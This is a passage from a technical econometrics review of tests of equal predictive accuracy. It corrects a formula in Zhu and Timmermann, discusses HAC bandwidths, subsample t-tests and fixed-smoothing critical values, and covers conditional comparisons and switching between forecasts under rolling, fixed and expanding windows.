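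Zhu and Timmermann derive the net effect in their Proposition 5 for independent shocks with variance 1, third moment k3 and fourth moment k4 (k3 = 0 and k4 = 3 for normal shocks). The result is broadly correct, but a slip in the printed proof changes the formula.

Take two loss differentials that are ℓ periods apart, with ℓ between 1 and m. Their estimation windows share j = m − ℓ shocks. Let P be the sum of the ℓ shocks that are only in the earlier window, Q the sum of the j shared shocks, and R the sum of the ℓ shocks that are only in the later window. The estimation errors are then aₜ = (P + Q)/m and aₜ₊ℓ = (Q + R)/m. Since P, Q and R are independent with mean zero and variances ℓ, j and ℓ,

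E[aₜ²aₜ₊ℓ²] = (2ℓj + ℓ² + E[Q⁴])/m⁴

The fourth moment of a sum of j independent shocks is E[Q⁴] = 3j(j − 1) + j·k4. Zhu and Timmermann have j(j − 1) + j·k4, without the factor of 3. For j = 2, (ε₁ + ε₂)⁴ equals ε₁⁴ + ε₂⁴ + 6ε₁²ε₂² plus terms with mean zero, so its expected value is 2k4 + 6. This matches the first formula, while theirs gives 2k4 + 2.

Subtracting c⁴ = 1/m² leaves the covariance between the two squared estimation errors, which is [2j² + (k4 − 3)j]/m⁴. The effect of the shock that enters the window adds two negative terms, and the autocovariance at lag ℓ is

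γℓ = [2j² + (k4 − 3)j]/m⁴ − 4j/m³ − 2k3/(m²√m)

Beyond lag m it is zero. The variance itself, where the same slip occurs again, is γ₀ = 8/m + 2/m² + (k4 − 3)/m³. Adding up all the autocovariances gives the long-run variance, and dividing by γ₀ gives the variance of the test statistic when the analyst uses the plain variance in the denominator:

V = [16m²/3 − 4k3·m√m + (k4 + 1)m + 2/3] / [8m² + 2m + k4 − 3]

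The printed version is [4m² − 4k3·m√m + (k4 + 3)m] / [8m² + k4 − 1]. As m grows, the corrected V tends to 2/3 and the printed one to 1/2. In a long window, the shocks that enter the estimation window lower V by 1/2, and the persistence of the estimation error raises it by 1/6, an increase that the printed version omits.

Zhu and Timmermann's own simulations support the correction. They drew shocks from a lognormal distribution with parameter 0.5, reversed their signs and standardised them, which makes k3 about −1.75 and k4 about 8.9. With 20,000 forecasts and 10,000 artificial samples, a nominal 5% test rejected the true unconditional null at the rates in the second column.

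| Window m | Simulated | Corrected formula | Printed formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 9.6% | 9.4% | 9.2% |
| 5 | 7.6% | 7.5% | 6.7% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 5.4% | 4.1% |
| 30 | 3.5% | 3.5% | 2.0% |

At m = 30 the printed formula misses by about eight times the simulation's standard error.

With normal shocks the autocovariances simplify, and the autocorrelation at lag ℓ is close to −(1 − ℓ²/m²)/(4m). For m = 25 the first autocorrelation is only −0.01, which is too small to detect in a plot of the autocorrelations of 1,000 loss differentials, where each has a standard error of about 0.03. But the 24 autocorrelations are all negative, and together they reduce V to 0.68. A nominal 5% test then rejects a true null only about 1.7% of the time. *ForeComp* reports a simulated rate of 1.9% for this case with n = 1,000.

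These figures assume that n is much larger than m. When the two are similar, the statistic is not close to normal, and the errors partly offset each other. With m and n both equal to 125, the simulated rate in *ForeComp* is 4.7%, so the plain variance does little harm in such samples if the shocks are normal.

Skewness can make the test reject too often instead of too rarely. If the true mean is positive and the shocks have a long left tail, an occasional large negative shock causes a large loss for forecast 1, which is usually positive. The shock then stays in the window, distorts the rolling mean and keeps raising forecast 1's loss for m more periods. Bad months are therefore followed by more bad months, which raises the rejection rate. With a lognormal parameter of 1 and m = 30, V is about 1.7 and the simulated rejection rate is 12%. If the same shocks had their long tail on the right,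 V would fall below 2/3 and the test would hardly ever reject.

### What the result says about Giacomini and White

Zhu and Timmermann present Proposition 5 as a refutation of Giacomini and White's claim that this statistic has a standard normal limit, which they write "does not hold". This is a little unfair, because Giacomini and White use the plain variance only for the conditional null. For the unconditional null they use the long-run variance, and with a consistent estimate of it their statistic has the right limit in this example.

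Zhu and Timmermann accept in a remark that a HAC estimator would fix the problem. The criticism therefore applies to analysts who compute the one-step conditional statistic with a constant test function and interpret it as a test of average accuracy.

The correct denominator also depends on which hypothesis is true. The plain variance is correct for McCracken's artificial process in the previous section, where adding estimated autocovariances only adds noise, but it is wrong for the running example. When m is large, the data can make the two processes almost impossible to distinguish, so the analyst has to choose the denominator based on the hypothesis they want to test.

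### Choosing a bandwidth

A HAC estimator needs a bandwidth, which in the Newey-West version is the lag at which the weights reach zero. Zhu and Timmermann point out that this is a drawback with rolling windows, where the dependence lasts as long as the estimation window but common rules for the bandwidth depend only on n.

In the running example with m = 25 and normal shocks, the long-run variance is 0.68 times the plain variance. With n = 1,000, a popular rule gives a bandwidth of 7. A Newey-West estimator with that bandwidth converges to 0.94 times the plain variance, so it makes less than a fifth of the correction. Setting the bandwidth equal to the window, 25, gives 0.80, because the longer lags still receive little weight. A bandwidth of 100 gives 0.71.

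The drawback of a longer bandwidth is that the analyst has to estimate more autocovariances from the same data. McCracken tried several options in his 2019 simulations. Using m − 1 lags gave more accurate rejection rates in large samples but less accurate ones in small samples. For one-step forecasts, using no lags had the opposite effect. If m exceeds n, as it often does in macroeconomics, a bandwidth of m is not feasible because no two forecasts in the evaluation sample are that far apart. He settled on the rule that depends on n, which did at least as well overall.

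HAC estimation is still usable with rolling windows. With normal shocks, ignoring the distant autocovariances makes the test too cautious, so it loses some power but does not produce false discoveries. The more serious errors come from skewed shocks, noise in the variance estimate, and persistent outcomes.

### Subsample t-tests

Zhu and Timmermann recommend a method that avoids estimating autocovariances. It follows Ibragimov and Müller, who developed it for other problems with dependent data. The analyst divides the n loss differentials into K consecutive blocks of equal length, averages each block, and applies an ordinary t-test to the K averages:

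S = √K · d̄ / s

where s is the standard deviation of the block averages. If the blocks are long, their averages are nearly independent and nearly normal, however the loss differentials within a block depend on each other. The unknown long-run variance affects the numerator and the denominator equally and cancels. In large samples S follows Student's t-distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

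They prove this in their Proposition 6 for any loss function and any estimator on a rolling window. The loss differential must be stationary, have somewhat more than two finite moments, and have dependence that fades fast enough. Stationarity rules out a shift in volatility halfway through the sample, which would give the blocks different variances, whereas Giacomini and White allow the distribution of the data to change over time.

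The subsample test controls size well in difficult cases. With a lognormal parameter of 1.5, k4 exceeds 10,000, and even the corrected formula for V is inaccurate at n = 20,000. In this case, with m = 30, the plain-variance test rejected a true null 47% of the time, the Newey-West version 24%, and a subsample test with two blocks 6.4%.

With only two blocks, however, the statistic is the sum of the two block averages divided by the absolute difference between them, and the 5% critical value with one degree of freedom is 12.7. The test therefore rejects only if the two averages have the same sign and the smaller is at least 85% of the larger. Suppose forecast 2 beats forecast 1 by 0.10 in the first half of the sample and by 0.13 in the second. The statistic is 0.23/0.03 = 7.7, so the test does not reject, no matter how many forecasts went into each average.

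Simulations in *ForeComp* confirm that using only two blocks greatly reduces power. With 1,000 forecasts and every test adjusted to have a size of exactly 5%, the two-block test rejected a false null 19% of the time. Power rose to 57% with five blocks and 71% with ten, compared with 75% to 81% for the tests based on a long-run variance. Zhu and Timmermann report only size, so their simulations do not show this loss of power. More blocks are usually better, but each block should be long compared with m. With m = 120 and n = 100, even two blocks are too short for the theory to apply, because the estimation windows at the start and end of the sample still overlap.

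### Critical values that allow for a noisy variance

Standard HAC theory treats the estimated long-run variance as if it were exact, which is reasonable only when the bandwidth is small relative to n. Fixed-smoothing methods assume instead that the bandwidth remains a fixed share b of the sample. The variance estimate then stays random even in the limit, and the critical values become larger to account for it. For the Newey-West weights, Kiefer and Vogelsang give an approximation for a two-sided 5% test:

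1.96 + 2.97b + 0.416b² − 0.532b³

When b is close to zero, the critical value is close to the normal one. With n = 100 and a bandwidth of 13, b is 0.13 and the critical value rises to 2.35.

Two related estimators of the long-run variance use waves instead of autocovariances. The first calculates a coefficient for how strongly the loss differential moves with each of a few slow cosine waves, then averages the squared coefficients. It uses slow waves because the long-run variance depends on the slowest movements in a series. With B waves, the test statistic follows a t-distribution with B degrees of freedom. The second estimator uses pairs of sine and cosine waves at the lowest frequencies, and each pair adds two degrees of freedom. The table lists the default settings in *ForeComp* for 100 forecasts, with the subsample test for comparison.

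| Method | Setting for n = 100 | 5% critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Newey-West, normal critical value | bandwidth 4 | 1.96 |
| Newey-West, fixed-smoothing | bandwidth 13 | 2.35 |
| Cosine waves | 8 waves | 2.31 |
| Sine and cosine pairs | 4 frequencies | 2.31 |
| Subsample t-test | 2 blocks | 12.71 |
| Subsample t-test | 10 blocks | 2.26 |

Using a long bandwidth without the larger critical value makes the test reject a true null even more often. *ForeComp* reports simulations of the running example with 75 one-step forecasts, averaged over four window lengths. A Newey-West test with the longer bandwidth rejected a true null 9.9% of the time with normal critical values and 4.4% of the time with fixed-smoothing critical values. The adjusted critical values did not reduce power once all the tests had the same size.

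The choice of variance estimator and critical value can change an empirical conclusion. *ForeComp* compares professional forecasts of current-quarter US output growth with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original Diebold-Mariano statistic is 2.79 and the usual Newey-West version is 2.24, and both reject equal accuracy at the 5% level. With a bandwidth of 9 the statistic is 2.26, but the fixed-smoothing critical value is 2.64, so the test does not reject. The cosine, sine-and-cosine and five-block tests do not reject either. The two rejections depend on treating a rough variance estimate as exact. The professionals may still have been more accurate, and 40 quarters may be too few to show it.

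### When the loss differential is strongly dependent

None of these methods works if the loss differential moves so slowly that the evaluation sample contains only one or two swings. Laura Coroneo and Fabrizio Iacone study this problem in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*. They model the loss differential as its mean plus an autoregression whose coefficient is close to 1. What counts as close depends on the sample size, so a coefficient of 0.95 may be harmless with 5,000 observations but make the tests very unreliable with 50.

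In the extreme case, the average loss differential does not converge to a constant as n grows. With a bandwidth small relative to n, the Diebold-Mariano statistic diverges whether or not the null is true. Fixed-smoothing methods prevent the divergence, but the statistic still has fatter tails than its critical values allow for, so the test rejects too often. The statistic's limiting distribution is also the same under the null and the alternative, so the test cannot distinguish them.

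A simulation shows how this happens without any estimation error. The outcome is a constant plus a persistent predictor plus noise. One forecaster knows the effect of the predictor but leaves out the constant, and the other uses only the long-run mean. The second forecaster's squared error is large whenever the predictor is far from zero, which can last for a long time. Coroneo and Iacone then vary the predictor's autocorrelation, with 100 forecasts, a bandwidth of 10 and fixed-smoothing critical values:

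- With an autocorrelation of zero, the test rejects a true null 4.4% of the time and a false one 99% of the time.
- With 0.85, it rejects the true null 12.6% of the time and the false one only 8.7% of the time.
- With 0.99, it rejects either null about 64% of the time.

In the middle case, a rejection would be slightly more likely if the forecasts were equally accurate than if they were not.

The problem is most likely to occur when a good forecast is compared with a naive one, a common way to show that a method has value. Coroneo and Iacone compare an autoregressive forecast of euro-area inflation with a ten-year rolling average, over 44 quarters from 2010 to 2020. Two quarters ahead, the rolling average has a mean squared error of 1.02, nearly three times the autoregression's 0.35. Inflation stayed below its earlier average for years, so the loss differential has a first-order autocorrelation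 of 0.83. With a bandwidth of 6, the test statistic is only 1.92, not significant even at the 10% level.

With a bandwidth of 2, the test statistic is 2.84 and the test rejects at the 5% level, but Coroneo and Iacone discard this result because short bandwidths are the least reliable under strong dependence. Perversely, it can therefore be harder to prove superiority over a bad benchmark than over a fairly good one.

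This mechanism differs from the one in the running example, where outcomes are independent around their mean and each autocorrelation is tiny. The two can occur together in applied work, since a long rolling average of a persistent series is both an estimated forecast and a poor one. Coroneo and Iacone recommend checking the loss differential for a unit root before testing. The check is better than nothing, but with 44 observations a failure to reject may just reflect low power. They also mention sequential tests that need no assumption about dependence, but these require a known bound on the loss differential, which squared error does not have.

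### Fixed windows

With a fixed window, the dependence never fades, because all n forecasts contain the same estimation error a. The loss differential becomes

dₜ₊₁ = a² − c² − 2(c + a)εₜ₊₁

Before the estimation sample is drawn, a² has an expected value of 1/m = c², so the expected loss differential is zero at every date and the unconditional null is true. Once the sample is drawn, a² − c² is a constant that is almost never zero.

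Suppose that m = 25, the true mean is 0.2 and the estimation error is 0.3, so that forecast 1 is always 0.5. The average loss differential converges to 0.09 − 0.04 = 0.05, and the loss differential has a standard deviation of 2 × 0.5 = 1. The t-statistic is therefore about 0.05√n on average, which is 0.5 with 100 forecasts, 1.6 with 1,000 and 5 with 10,000. If the error had been 0.1 instead, forecast 1 would always be 0.3, and the statistic would be about −0.05√n. Two economists who study the same process in different samples could thus become increasingly certain of opposite conclusions as they add forecasts, although the null is true for both.

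McCracken worked through the algebra in the 2019 paper and published this counterexample in *Econometrica* in 2020. In general, the t-statistic centres on √n(a − c)/2, apart from its sign. With normal shocks, the probability of rejecting the true null depends only on the ratio of n to m. It is 11% when n equals m, 70% when n is 40 times m, and approaches 100% as this ratio grows. The simulations in the 2019 paper also give 70% for m = 25 and n = 1,000, although they use a Newey-West estimator.

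A HAC estimator cannot correct this problem because it uses only one sample. Across repeated samples, the loss differential has the same positive autocovariance at every lag, 2/m² for normal shocks, so the long-run variance is infinite. Within a single sample, however, a² − c² is a constant. Subtracting the sample mean removes it and leaves independent noise, so no plot or diagnostic test of the loss differential would reveal the problem.

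The equal autocovariances also explain why the example meets Diebold's assumption: they depend only on the distance between dates, but they never fade.

Giacomini and White thought that their theorem covered fixed windows because the loss differential depends on only m + 1 observations. McCracken speculates that they misread a lemma by White and Domowitz. The lemma applies to functions of a limited number of consecutive observations, which inherit the fading dependence of the data. Under a fixed window, the m + 1 observations are not consecutive, because the latest outcome moves further and further away from the first m.

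The test still has a sensible interpretation if the analyst changes the hypothesis to compare two specific forecasting rules with their parameters already set. Given the estimation sample, a constant forecast of 0.5 is worse than a forecast of zero when the true mean is 0.2, and the test is right to detect this. But it cannot show which method would be better on average across the estimation samples that might have occurred, which is what the unconditional null is about.

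### Expanding windows

Giacomini and White's theory excludes expanding windows, so results for this scheme do not contradict their theorems. These results still matter for analysts who apply the test with expanding windows.

The first difficulty is that the hypothesis of equal expected accuracy can be true at one sample size and false at another, because one of the two methods keeps improving as observations are added. In the running example with a true mean of 0.2, the expected loss differential is zero after 25 observations but −0.03 after 100.

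Zhu and Timmermann get around this with an artificial competitor. The outcome is pure noise with mean zero and variance 1, forecast 1 is the average of all t observations so far, and forecast 2 is 1/√t. After 100 observations, for example, forecast 2 is 0.1. Both forecasts then have an expected squared error of 1 + 1/t, and the unconditional null holds at every date. (They introduce the example by saying that this null "cannot hold" with an expanding window, but the example satisfies it. What fails is the normal approximation.)

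The approximation fails because the estimation errors at different dates are too highly correlated. The averages of the first s and first t observations, with s < t, have a correlation of √(s/t). If the first estimation sample is a quarter of all the data, the first and last estimates have a correlation of 0.5, however large the total sample is. The errors therefore never divide into many nearly independent pieces, as a central limit theorem requires.

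Let λ = m/(m + n) be the share of the data used for the first estimate, and let B(u) be a Brownian motion. The proof shows that the plain-variance statistic converges to

[½∫(B²/u² − 1/u)du + ∫(1/√u − B/u)dB] / √∫(1/√u − B/u)²du

with each integral running from λ to 1. The first integral in the numerator comes from the squared estimation errors and the second from the new shocks. With a rolling window of fixed length, both parts would become normal as n grew. Here, the first part stays non-normal and the denominator stays random.

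Zhu and Timmermann simulated the limit and calculated how often an analyst who uses the critical value 1.96 would reject a true null. They report 25% when λ is 0.05, 16% when it is 0.5 and 5.4% when it is 0.99. On these figures, analysts who start forecasting early in the sample would reject a true null far too often.

The larger figures are doubtful because the formula printed in the proposition subtracts the second integral, whereas the last steps of the proof add it, as above. The sign matters because the two integrals are negatively correlated, for the same reason as in the rolling case: a shock that favours forecast 1 today can increase its estimation error later. For λ = 0.05, the variance of the numerator is 0.66 times the average squared denominator with the correct sign, and about 2.0 times with the printed one. Only the second ratio is easy to reconcile with a rejection rate of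 25%, so the reported sizes probably describe the misprinted formula, and the test's true size is likely to be much closer to 5%. The limit is non-standard with either sign, so the critical value of 1.96 has no theoretical justification.

A more practical hypothesis for expanding windows is that the expected loss differentials average zero over the evaluation period, with one method better early on and the other later. McCracken notes that he and Clark developed a test of this hypothesis for both rolling and expanding windows. In their theory, the coefficients on the extra predictors shrink as the sample grows, so the small model's bias stays comparable in size to the large model's estimation error. They use a bootstrap to obtain the critical values.

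## Conditional comparisons that use less than the full information set

The proofs that estimated forecasts violate the conditional null all condition on the full information set. Zhu and Timmermann quote Giacomini and White's remark that the information set may be smaller, "although this is a leading case of interest", and then consider only the full set. With less information, the conditional null can be true for quite ordinary processes, but the test then addresses a narrower question.

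### What changes when the information set shrinks

Write Gₜ for the smaller information set. The expected loss differential given Gₜ is an average of the expected differentials given the full set:

E[dₜ₊₁ | Gₜ] = E[(f2ₜ − f1ₜ)(2μₜ − f1ₜ − f2ₜ) | Gₜ]

The proof of the midpoint condition took the gap between the forecasts outside the expectation, which is valid only if the gap is known given the information set Gₜ. If it isn't, equal conditional predictive ability requires only that the product of the gap and the outcome's deviation from the midpoint average zero given Gₜ, and the conditional mean need not lie at the midpoint on any date.

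If Gₜ contains both forecasts, the null again implies a version of the midpoint condition, in which the forecasts' midpoint must equal E[yₜ₊₁ | Gₜ] whenever they differ. In the running example this expectation is always 0.2, so the null fails even when Gₜ contains only the two forecasts. A smaller information set can therefore make the null hold in this example only if it omits at least one of the forecasts, which anyone comparing them has already seen. That omission may be reasonable for a regulator who wants to know which risk model does better in a crisis. But if the regulator finds no difference, a forecaster might still be able to pick the better forecast by looking at the forecasts themselves.

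A small information set also makes the null easier to test. Suppose Gₜ records only which of a few states the economy is in, and the test function contains an indicator for each state. The product of the loss differential and each indicator has mean zero if and only if the expected loss differential is zero in every state. The test therefore checks every restriction the null imposes, whereas with the full information set, a variable left out of the test function could still predict the loss differential.

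As with the unconditional null, the plain variance is no longer justified once Gₜ excludes past loss differentials, so the analyst generally needs a HAC estimator or a bootstrap.

### The running example with less information

In the running example with m = 25, normal shocks and a true mean of 0.2, the expected loss differential given the full information set is aₜ² − 0.04, where aₜ is the estimation error. Given a smaller information set Gₜ, it is E[aₜ² | Gₜ] − 0.04. The two forecasts therefore still have equal expected loss if Gₜ is uninformative about the size of the estimation error.

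The simplest case is a coin toss unrelated to the data. The expected differential is zero after both heads and tails, although the full conditional null is false at every date. The plain variance is still wrong. The true variance of the average over all periods is 0.68 times the plain variance. If the analyst uses only the periods after heads, half of the neighbouring observations drop out at random and the ratio rises to 0.84, so a nominal 5% test rejects the true null about 3% of the time. For the skewed shocks from the previous section, where the ratio was 1.7, the same calculation gives a rejection rate of about 9%.

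If the information set includes whether the rolling mean is more than 0.2 from the true mean, the forecasts no longer tie conditionally. The expected differentials calculated earlier are about +0.061 in 32% of periods and −0.028 in the rest. They average to zero, so the forecasts still tie unconditionally.

Detecting the difference takes a lot of data. The loss differential has a standard deviation of about 0.75 in periods when the rolling mean is far from the truth. If we treat these periods as uncorrelated, an expected t-statistic of 2 requires (2 × 0.75/0.061)², or about 600, such periods, so about 1,900 forecasts in all. The test would then reject only about half the time, and 80% power would take nearly twice as many forecasts.

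An analyst could not use this split in practice, because it depends on the true mean. The sign of the rolling mean is observable and turns out to work better:

| State | Share of periods | Expected differential | Forecasts in all for an expected t-statistic of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin shows heads | 50% | 0 | never |
| Rolling mean more than 0.2 from the truth | 32% | +0.061 | 1,900 |
| Rolling mean within 0.2 of the truth | 68% | −0.028 | 1,500 |
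| Rolling mean negative | 16% | +0.061 | 540 |
| Rolling mean positive | 84% | −0.012 | 13,000 |

When the rolling mean is negative, its sign is opposite to that of the true mean, so the zero forecast is always closer to the true mean. The two forecasts are also usually close together in these periods, which makes the loss differential less noisy. Conditioning on a single binary indicator, the sign of the rolling mean, is therefore enough to distinguish forecasts that are equally accurate on average, and choosing the right indicator makes the violation of equal conditional predictive ability much easier to detect.

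Most state variables that economists use are probably more informative about the estimation error than the coin toss and less informative than the rolling mean. Suppose the analyst conditions on the latest outcome, which is one of the 25 observations in the window. The expected differential is then (εₜ² − 1)/625, so even a shock of three standard deviations raises it only to 0.013. The conditional null is false, but the predictable share of the loss differential's variance is about 0.0016%, compared with 1% given the full information set. A recession indicator that reflects many recent outcomes would be more informative than the latest outcome alone, and one based on unrelated data would be less informative.

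### Testing within discrete states

Bauer and Kazak (2025), in *Conditional Method Confidence Set*, compare any number of forecasting methods separately in each of a few states, such as crisis and calm. Their null hypothesis for each state is that all the methods have the same expected loss in that state. It does not require equal expected losses conditional on anything else the forecaster knows.

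The procedure applies Hansen, Lunde and Nason's model confidence set to each state in turn:

1. Sort the losses by the state observed when the forecasters made their forecasts.
2. Within one state, compare each method's average loss with the average across all methods, and divide the difference by its standard error.
3. If the largest of these statistics exceeds a critical value, drop that method and repeat the comparison with the rest.
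4. Stop when the test no longer rejects, and keep the surviving methods.

The critical values come from a block bootstrap, which resamples runs of consecutive losses to preserve their dependence. If each test has a level of 5%, then in large samples the surviving set contains all the best methods for that state with probability at least 95%.

Bauer and Kazak mainly argue that the two-step rule of Giacomini and White can pick a winner in states where there is hardly any evidence of a difference. The rule tests all states jointly and, after a rejection, picks the method with the lower predicted loss in each state, even if a large difference in one state caused the rejection. They simulate 500 periods with two equally likely states and losses with a standard deviation of 1. Method 1 is better by 0.6 in state 1, and method 2 is better by only 0.03 in state 2. The joint test rejects 99% of the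 time, and in 40% of samples the rule wrongly picks method 1 in state 2. A separate test in state 2 rejects only 6% of the time.

This is a good objection to treating the rule's choices as findings. It matters less for a forecaster who has to issue a single forecast, since choosing the wrong method in state 2 adds only 0.03 to the loss per period. A forecaster who keeps both methods still has to choose between them, unless averaging them is an option.

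Neither the joint test nor the separate tests always have more power. If method 1 is better by 0.3 in state 1 and the methods tie in state 2, the separate test in state 1 rejects 66% of the time and the joint test 55%, because state 2 adds a degree of freedom but no evidence. If method 1 is better by 0.3 in state 1 and method 2 is better by 0.3 in state 2, the joint test rejects 86% of the time and each separate test about 66%. The error rates also differ, because Bauer and Kazak control the chance of a false elimination within each state, not across all of them. With five independent states and a true null in each, at least one of five separate 5% tests would reject about 23% of the time.

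Bauer and Kazak follow Giacomini and White in keeping the estimation window finite, so estimation error remains in the losses. They average over this error within each state instead of requiring it to be unpredictable, so their null can hold for estimated forecasts. Their simulations do not test this part of the theory, because they draw the losses directly from normal distributions instead of computing them from estimated forecasts.

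They also say that the method covers fixed windows, citing the lemma by White and Domowitz that McCracken thinks Giacomini and White misread. McCracken's counterexample therefore applies within each state too.

The theory needs two further assumptions. First, the ranking of any two methods within a state must not change over time, although the size of the difference may. This closes the gap between the null and the alternative in Giacomini and White, but it rules out cases where a method is better than another in one crisis and worse in the next. Second, each state must keep recurring as the sample grows.

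The second assumption fits poorly with Bauer and Kazak's application to expected shortfall, the average loss on a portfolio's worst days. Following bank regulations, they define stress as the worst 252-day period for a risk factor such as volatility or interest rates. This period is a single episode, selected because it was extreme, and a longer sample would not necessarily contain more like it. Their procedure excluded forecasts based on extreme-value theory for all 30 stocks, whereas a joint test often kept these conservative forecasts. They attribute the difference to the joint test's low power, which is plausible given how short the stress periods are.

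An analyst who splits the sample by a continuous variable, such as volatility, also has to choose the threshold. Odendahl, Rossi and Sekhposyan (2020), in *Comparing Forecast Performance with State Dependence*, search over a range of thresholds, for instance from the 15th to the 85th percentile of the state variable, and combine the resulting Wald statistics, for example by taking the largest. Because of this search, the usual chi-squared critical values no longer apply.

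They also use a finite rolling window and so keep estimation error in the comparison. But their variance estimate omits autocovariances, and they suggest adding lagged loss differentials to the regression if autocorrelation is a concern. This could take many lags with rolling windows, since the autocorrelation can last as long as the window. In their application to US stock returns, models with economic predictors did significantly worse than a simple average when volatility was high, and a few did slightly better when it was low.

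### Expected loss as a function of a state variable

Li, Liao and Quaedvlieg (2020), in *Conditional Superior Predictive Ability*, which a journal published in 2022, avoid splitting the sample at all. They estimate the expected loss differential as a smooth function of a state variable Xₜ and ask whether a benchmark is at least as good as its competitors at every value. With the competitor as forecast 1 and the benchmark as forecast 2, the null is

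E[dₜ₊₁ | Xₜ = x] ≥ 0 for every x in the chosen range

and it must hold for every competitor. Equal conditional accuracy is the borderline case in which the function is zero everywhere. The inequality makes a rejection easier to interpret, because it means that some competitor beats the benchmark in some states, and a plot of the function shows which.

To estimate the function, the analyst regresses the loss differential on polynomials or other flexible functions of Xₜ, using more terms as the sample grows. A HAC estimator gives a standard error at each value of x. The analyst then simulates normal draws to find a critical value that accounts for testing all values of x at once, and uses it to construct an upper confidence bound. The test rejects if this bound falls below zero anywhere. Before computing the final critical value, the analyst discards competitors and ranges of x for which the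 benchmark is clearly better, which increases power.

Li and colleagues illustrate the advantage of a conditional test over a test of average accuracy with a competitor whose expected loss differential given x is 1 − 1.5·exp(−x²), where x is standard normal. The benchmark is better by 0.13 on average but worse by 0.5 when x is zero. A test of average superiority almost never rejects, as it should. With three such competitors, the conditional test rejects 98% of the time if the errors are uncorrelated and 47% if their autocorrelation is 0.8.

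The test tends to be conservative. In simulations with one competitor that exactly matches the benchmark at a single value of x, a nominal 5% test rejected the true null between 0.3% and 4.8% of the time when it used a HAC estimator that first removes some of the autocorrelation with an autoregression. With the ordinary Newey-West estimator, it rejected up to 8.4% of the time.

The analyst can obtain a confidence set for the uniformly best method by running the test with each method as the benchmark and keeping those it does not reject. A uniformly best method may not exist. In the running example with the rolling mean as the state variable, each forecast is better at some values, so neither is uniformly best. Bauer and Kazak raise this as a limitation, since different methods often suit different states. They add that the theory requires a continuous function, which rules out a simple recession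 indicator as the state variable.

Whether two different forecasts could plausibly have exactly the same expected loss in every state depends on what information the state variable contains about the forecasts. Li and colleagues find such a tie hard to imagine. They are right when the state variable is the rolling mean, but when it is unrelated to the data in the running example, the expected loss differential is zero at every value of the state variable.

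Li and colleagues compare six models of daily stock-market volatility for 28 assets, using the VIX, an index of expected volatility, as the state variable. The best model on average was HARQ, which predicts volatility from its recent daily, weekly and monthly averages and gives the latest day less weight when its volatility was measured poorly. Against a long-memory competitor, a test of average accuracy rejected HARQ's superiority for 2 assets, while the conditional test rejected it for 13. Even a simple autoregression with one lag, whose average loss was more than twice HARQ's, beat HARQ in some states for 7 assets. Li and colleagues suggest that a model with a short memory adapts faster when markets are extremely volatile.

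These comparisons treat the forecasts as given, without modeling how they were estimated. Estimation error is therefore part of the observed losses, and the theory neither separates it out nor assumes that it vanishes. This works for a rolling window of fixed length if the expected loss differential at each value of the conditioning variable x stays the same over time. With an expanding window, the expected differential at a given x would usually change as the estimates improved.

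Even with a rolling window, the dependence caused by estimation could distort the standard errors. The volatility forecasts use windows of 1,000 days, so the loss differentials may have faint autocorrelations at up to about 1,000 lags. The autoregression in the preferred HAC estimator has at most four lags. Li and colleagues do not examine this in their simulations, which generate loss differentials directly. *Conditional evaluation of predictive models* (2024) introduces a command for running the test, but the same question about rolling windows remains.

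### When switching lowers expected loss

A forecaster may care less about whether two forecasts are exactly equally accurate than about whether switching between them would help. *Conditional Rotation Between Forecasting Models* (Zhu and Timmermann, 2021) derives conditions under which Giacomini and White's decision rule, re-estimated on a rolling window of past loss differentials, has a lower expected squared error than always using either forecast. It does not test a null of equal accuracy. The paper is a later version of *Monitoring Forecasting Performance* and appeared in a journal in 2022.

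The mechanism is easiest to see with nested models and known coefficients. Suppose that yₜ₊₁ = α + βxₜ + εₜ₊₁, where xₜ has mean zero and variance 1. Forecast 1 is α and forecast 2 is α + βxₜ, so

dₜ₊₁ = β²xₜ² + 2βxₜεₜ₊₁

Let zₜ be a "monitoring instrument", a variable the forecaster uses to track relative accuracy. Suppose it has mean zero and variance 1, is unrelated to xₜ², and predicts the product of the predictor and the next shock, with E[xₜεₜ₊₁ | zₜ] = ρzₜ. Then

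E[dₜ₊₁ | zₜ] = β² + 2βρzₜ

The first term is the larger model's average advantage, and the second is the part a forecaster can exploit by switching between models. If β = 0.1 and ρ = 0.2, the expected differential is 0.01 + 0.04zₜ, so the smaller model is better whenever zₜ is below −0.25. If the instrument is normally distributed, switching lowers the expected squared error by about 0.011 compared with always using the larger model and by 0.021 compared with always using the smaller one. If ρ = 0.02, the smaller model is better only when zₜ is below −2.5, and the gain over the larger model falls below 0.00001.

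Switching therefore helps only if the instrument is strong relative to the average difference between the models. A very good predictor leaves little to gain, because the model that contains it is nearly always the better choice. Zhu and Timmermann formalize this by letting β shrink in proportion to m^(−A) and the instrument's correlation with xₜεₜ₊₁ in proportion to m^(−B). Under their conditions, which require B to be less than half of A, the gain over either model is at least of order T^(−(A+B)), where T is the total sample size. They prove similar results for non-nested models. *Gains from Switching Between Forecasts* (Timmermann and Zhu, 2022) derives further bounds, including for predictors that are almost random walks.

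If zₜ predicts xₜεₜ₊₁, then εₜ₊₁ is predictable from xₜ and zₜ, so the larger model is misspecified. Instead of switching between forecasts, the forecaster could add the product xₜzₜ as a predictor. In Zhu and Timmermann's simulations, adding the product gave mean squared errors 5% to 10% lower than switching when the instrument was very strong. Switching did slightly better when the instrument was weak, because it avoided estimating additional coefficients in the forecasting model. Switching is also possible when the forecasts come from a survey or a central bank and outsiders cannot rebuild the model.

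Zhu and Timmermann treat estimation error differently from Giacomini and White. They include the error from both the forecasting regressions and the regression that guides the switching, but they let both windows grow in proportion to the sample. The coefficients shrink as the windows grow, so that estimation error does not become irrelevant too quickly. Their bounds are informative only when the stronger predictor's coefficient shrinks more slowly than 1/√m, so that its signal eventually outweighs the error in estimating it. The bounds do not cover the borderline case in the running example, where the true mean is exactly 1/√m. The gains they prove come from the relation between the instrument and the shocks, not from predicting estimation error in a short window.

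In simulations, switching can produce large gains only when the instrument is unusually good. One comparison used 100 observations for estimation, 100 for monitoring and 200 for evaluation, with a moderately strong predictor. Switching had a mean squared error 13% lower than the larger model's when the instrument's correlation with xₜεₜ₊₁ was 0.6, but 1.5% higher when the correlation was 0.006.

Zhu and Timmermann forecast US inflation from 1968 to 2014 by switching between Federal Reserve forecasts and the average of a professional survey, using the average loss differential over the past year as the instrument. When errors were measured against early data releases, switching gave a mean squared error 7% lower than that of the Federal Reserve's forecasts, the more accurate of the two, at horizons of three and four quarters. But for quarterly stock returns, where both the predictors and the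 instruments are weak, switching based on unemployment beat a simple historical average for only 3 of 17 predictors.

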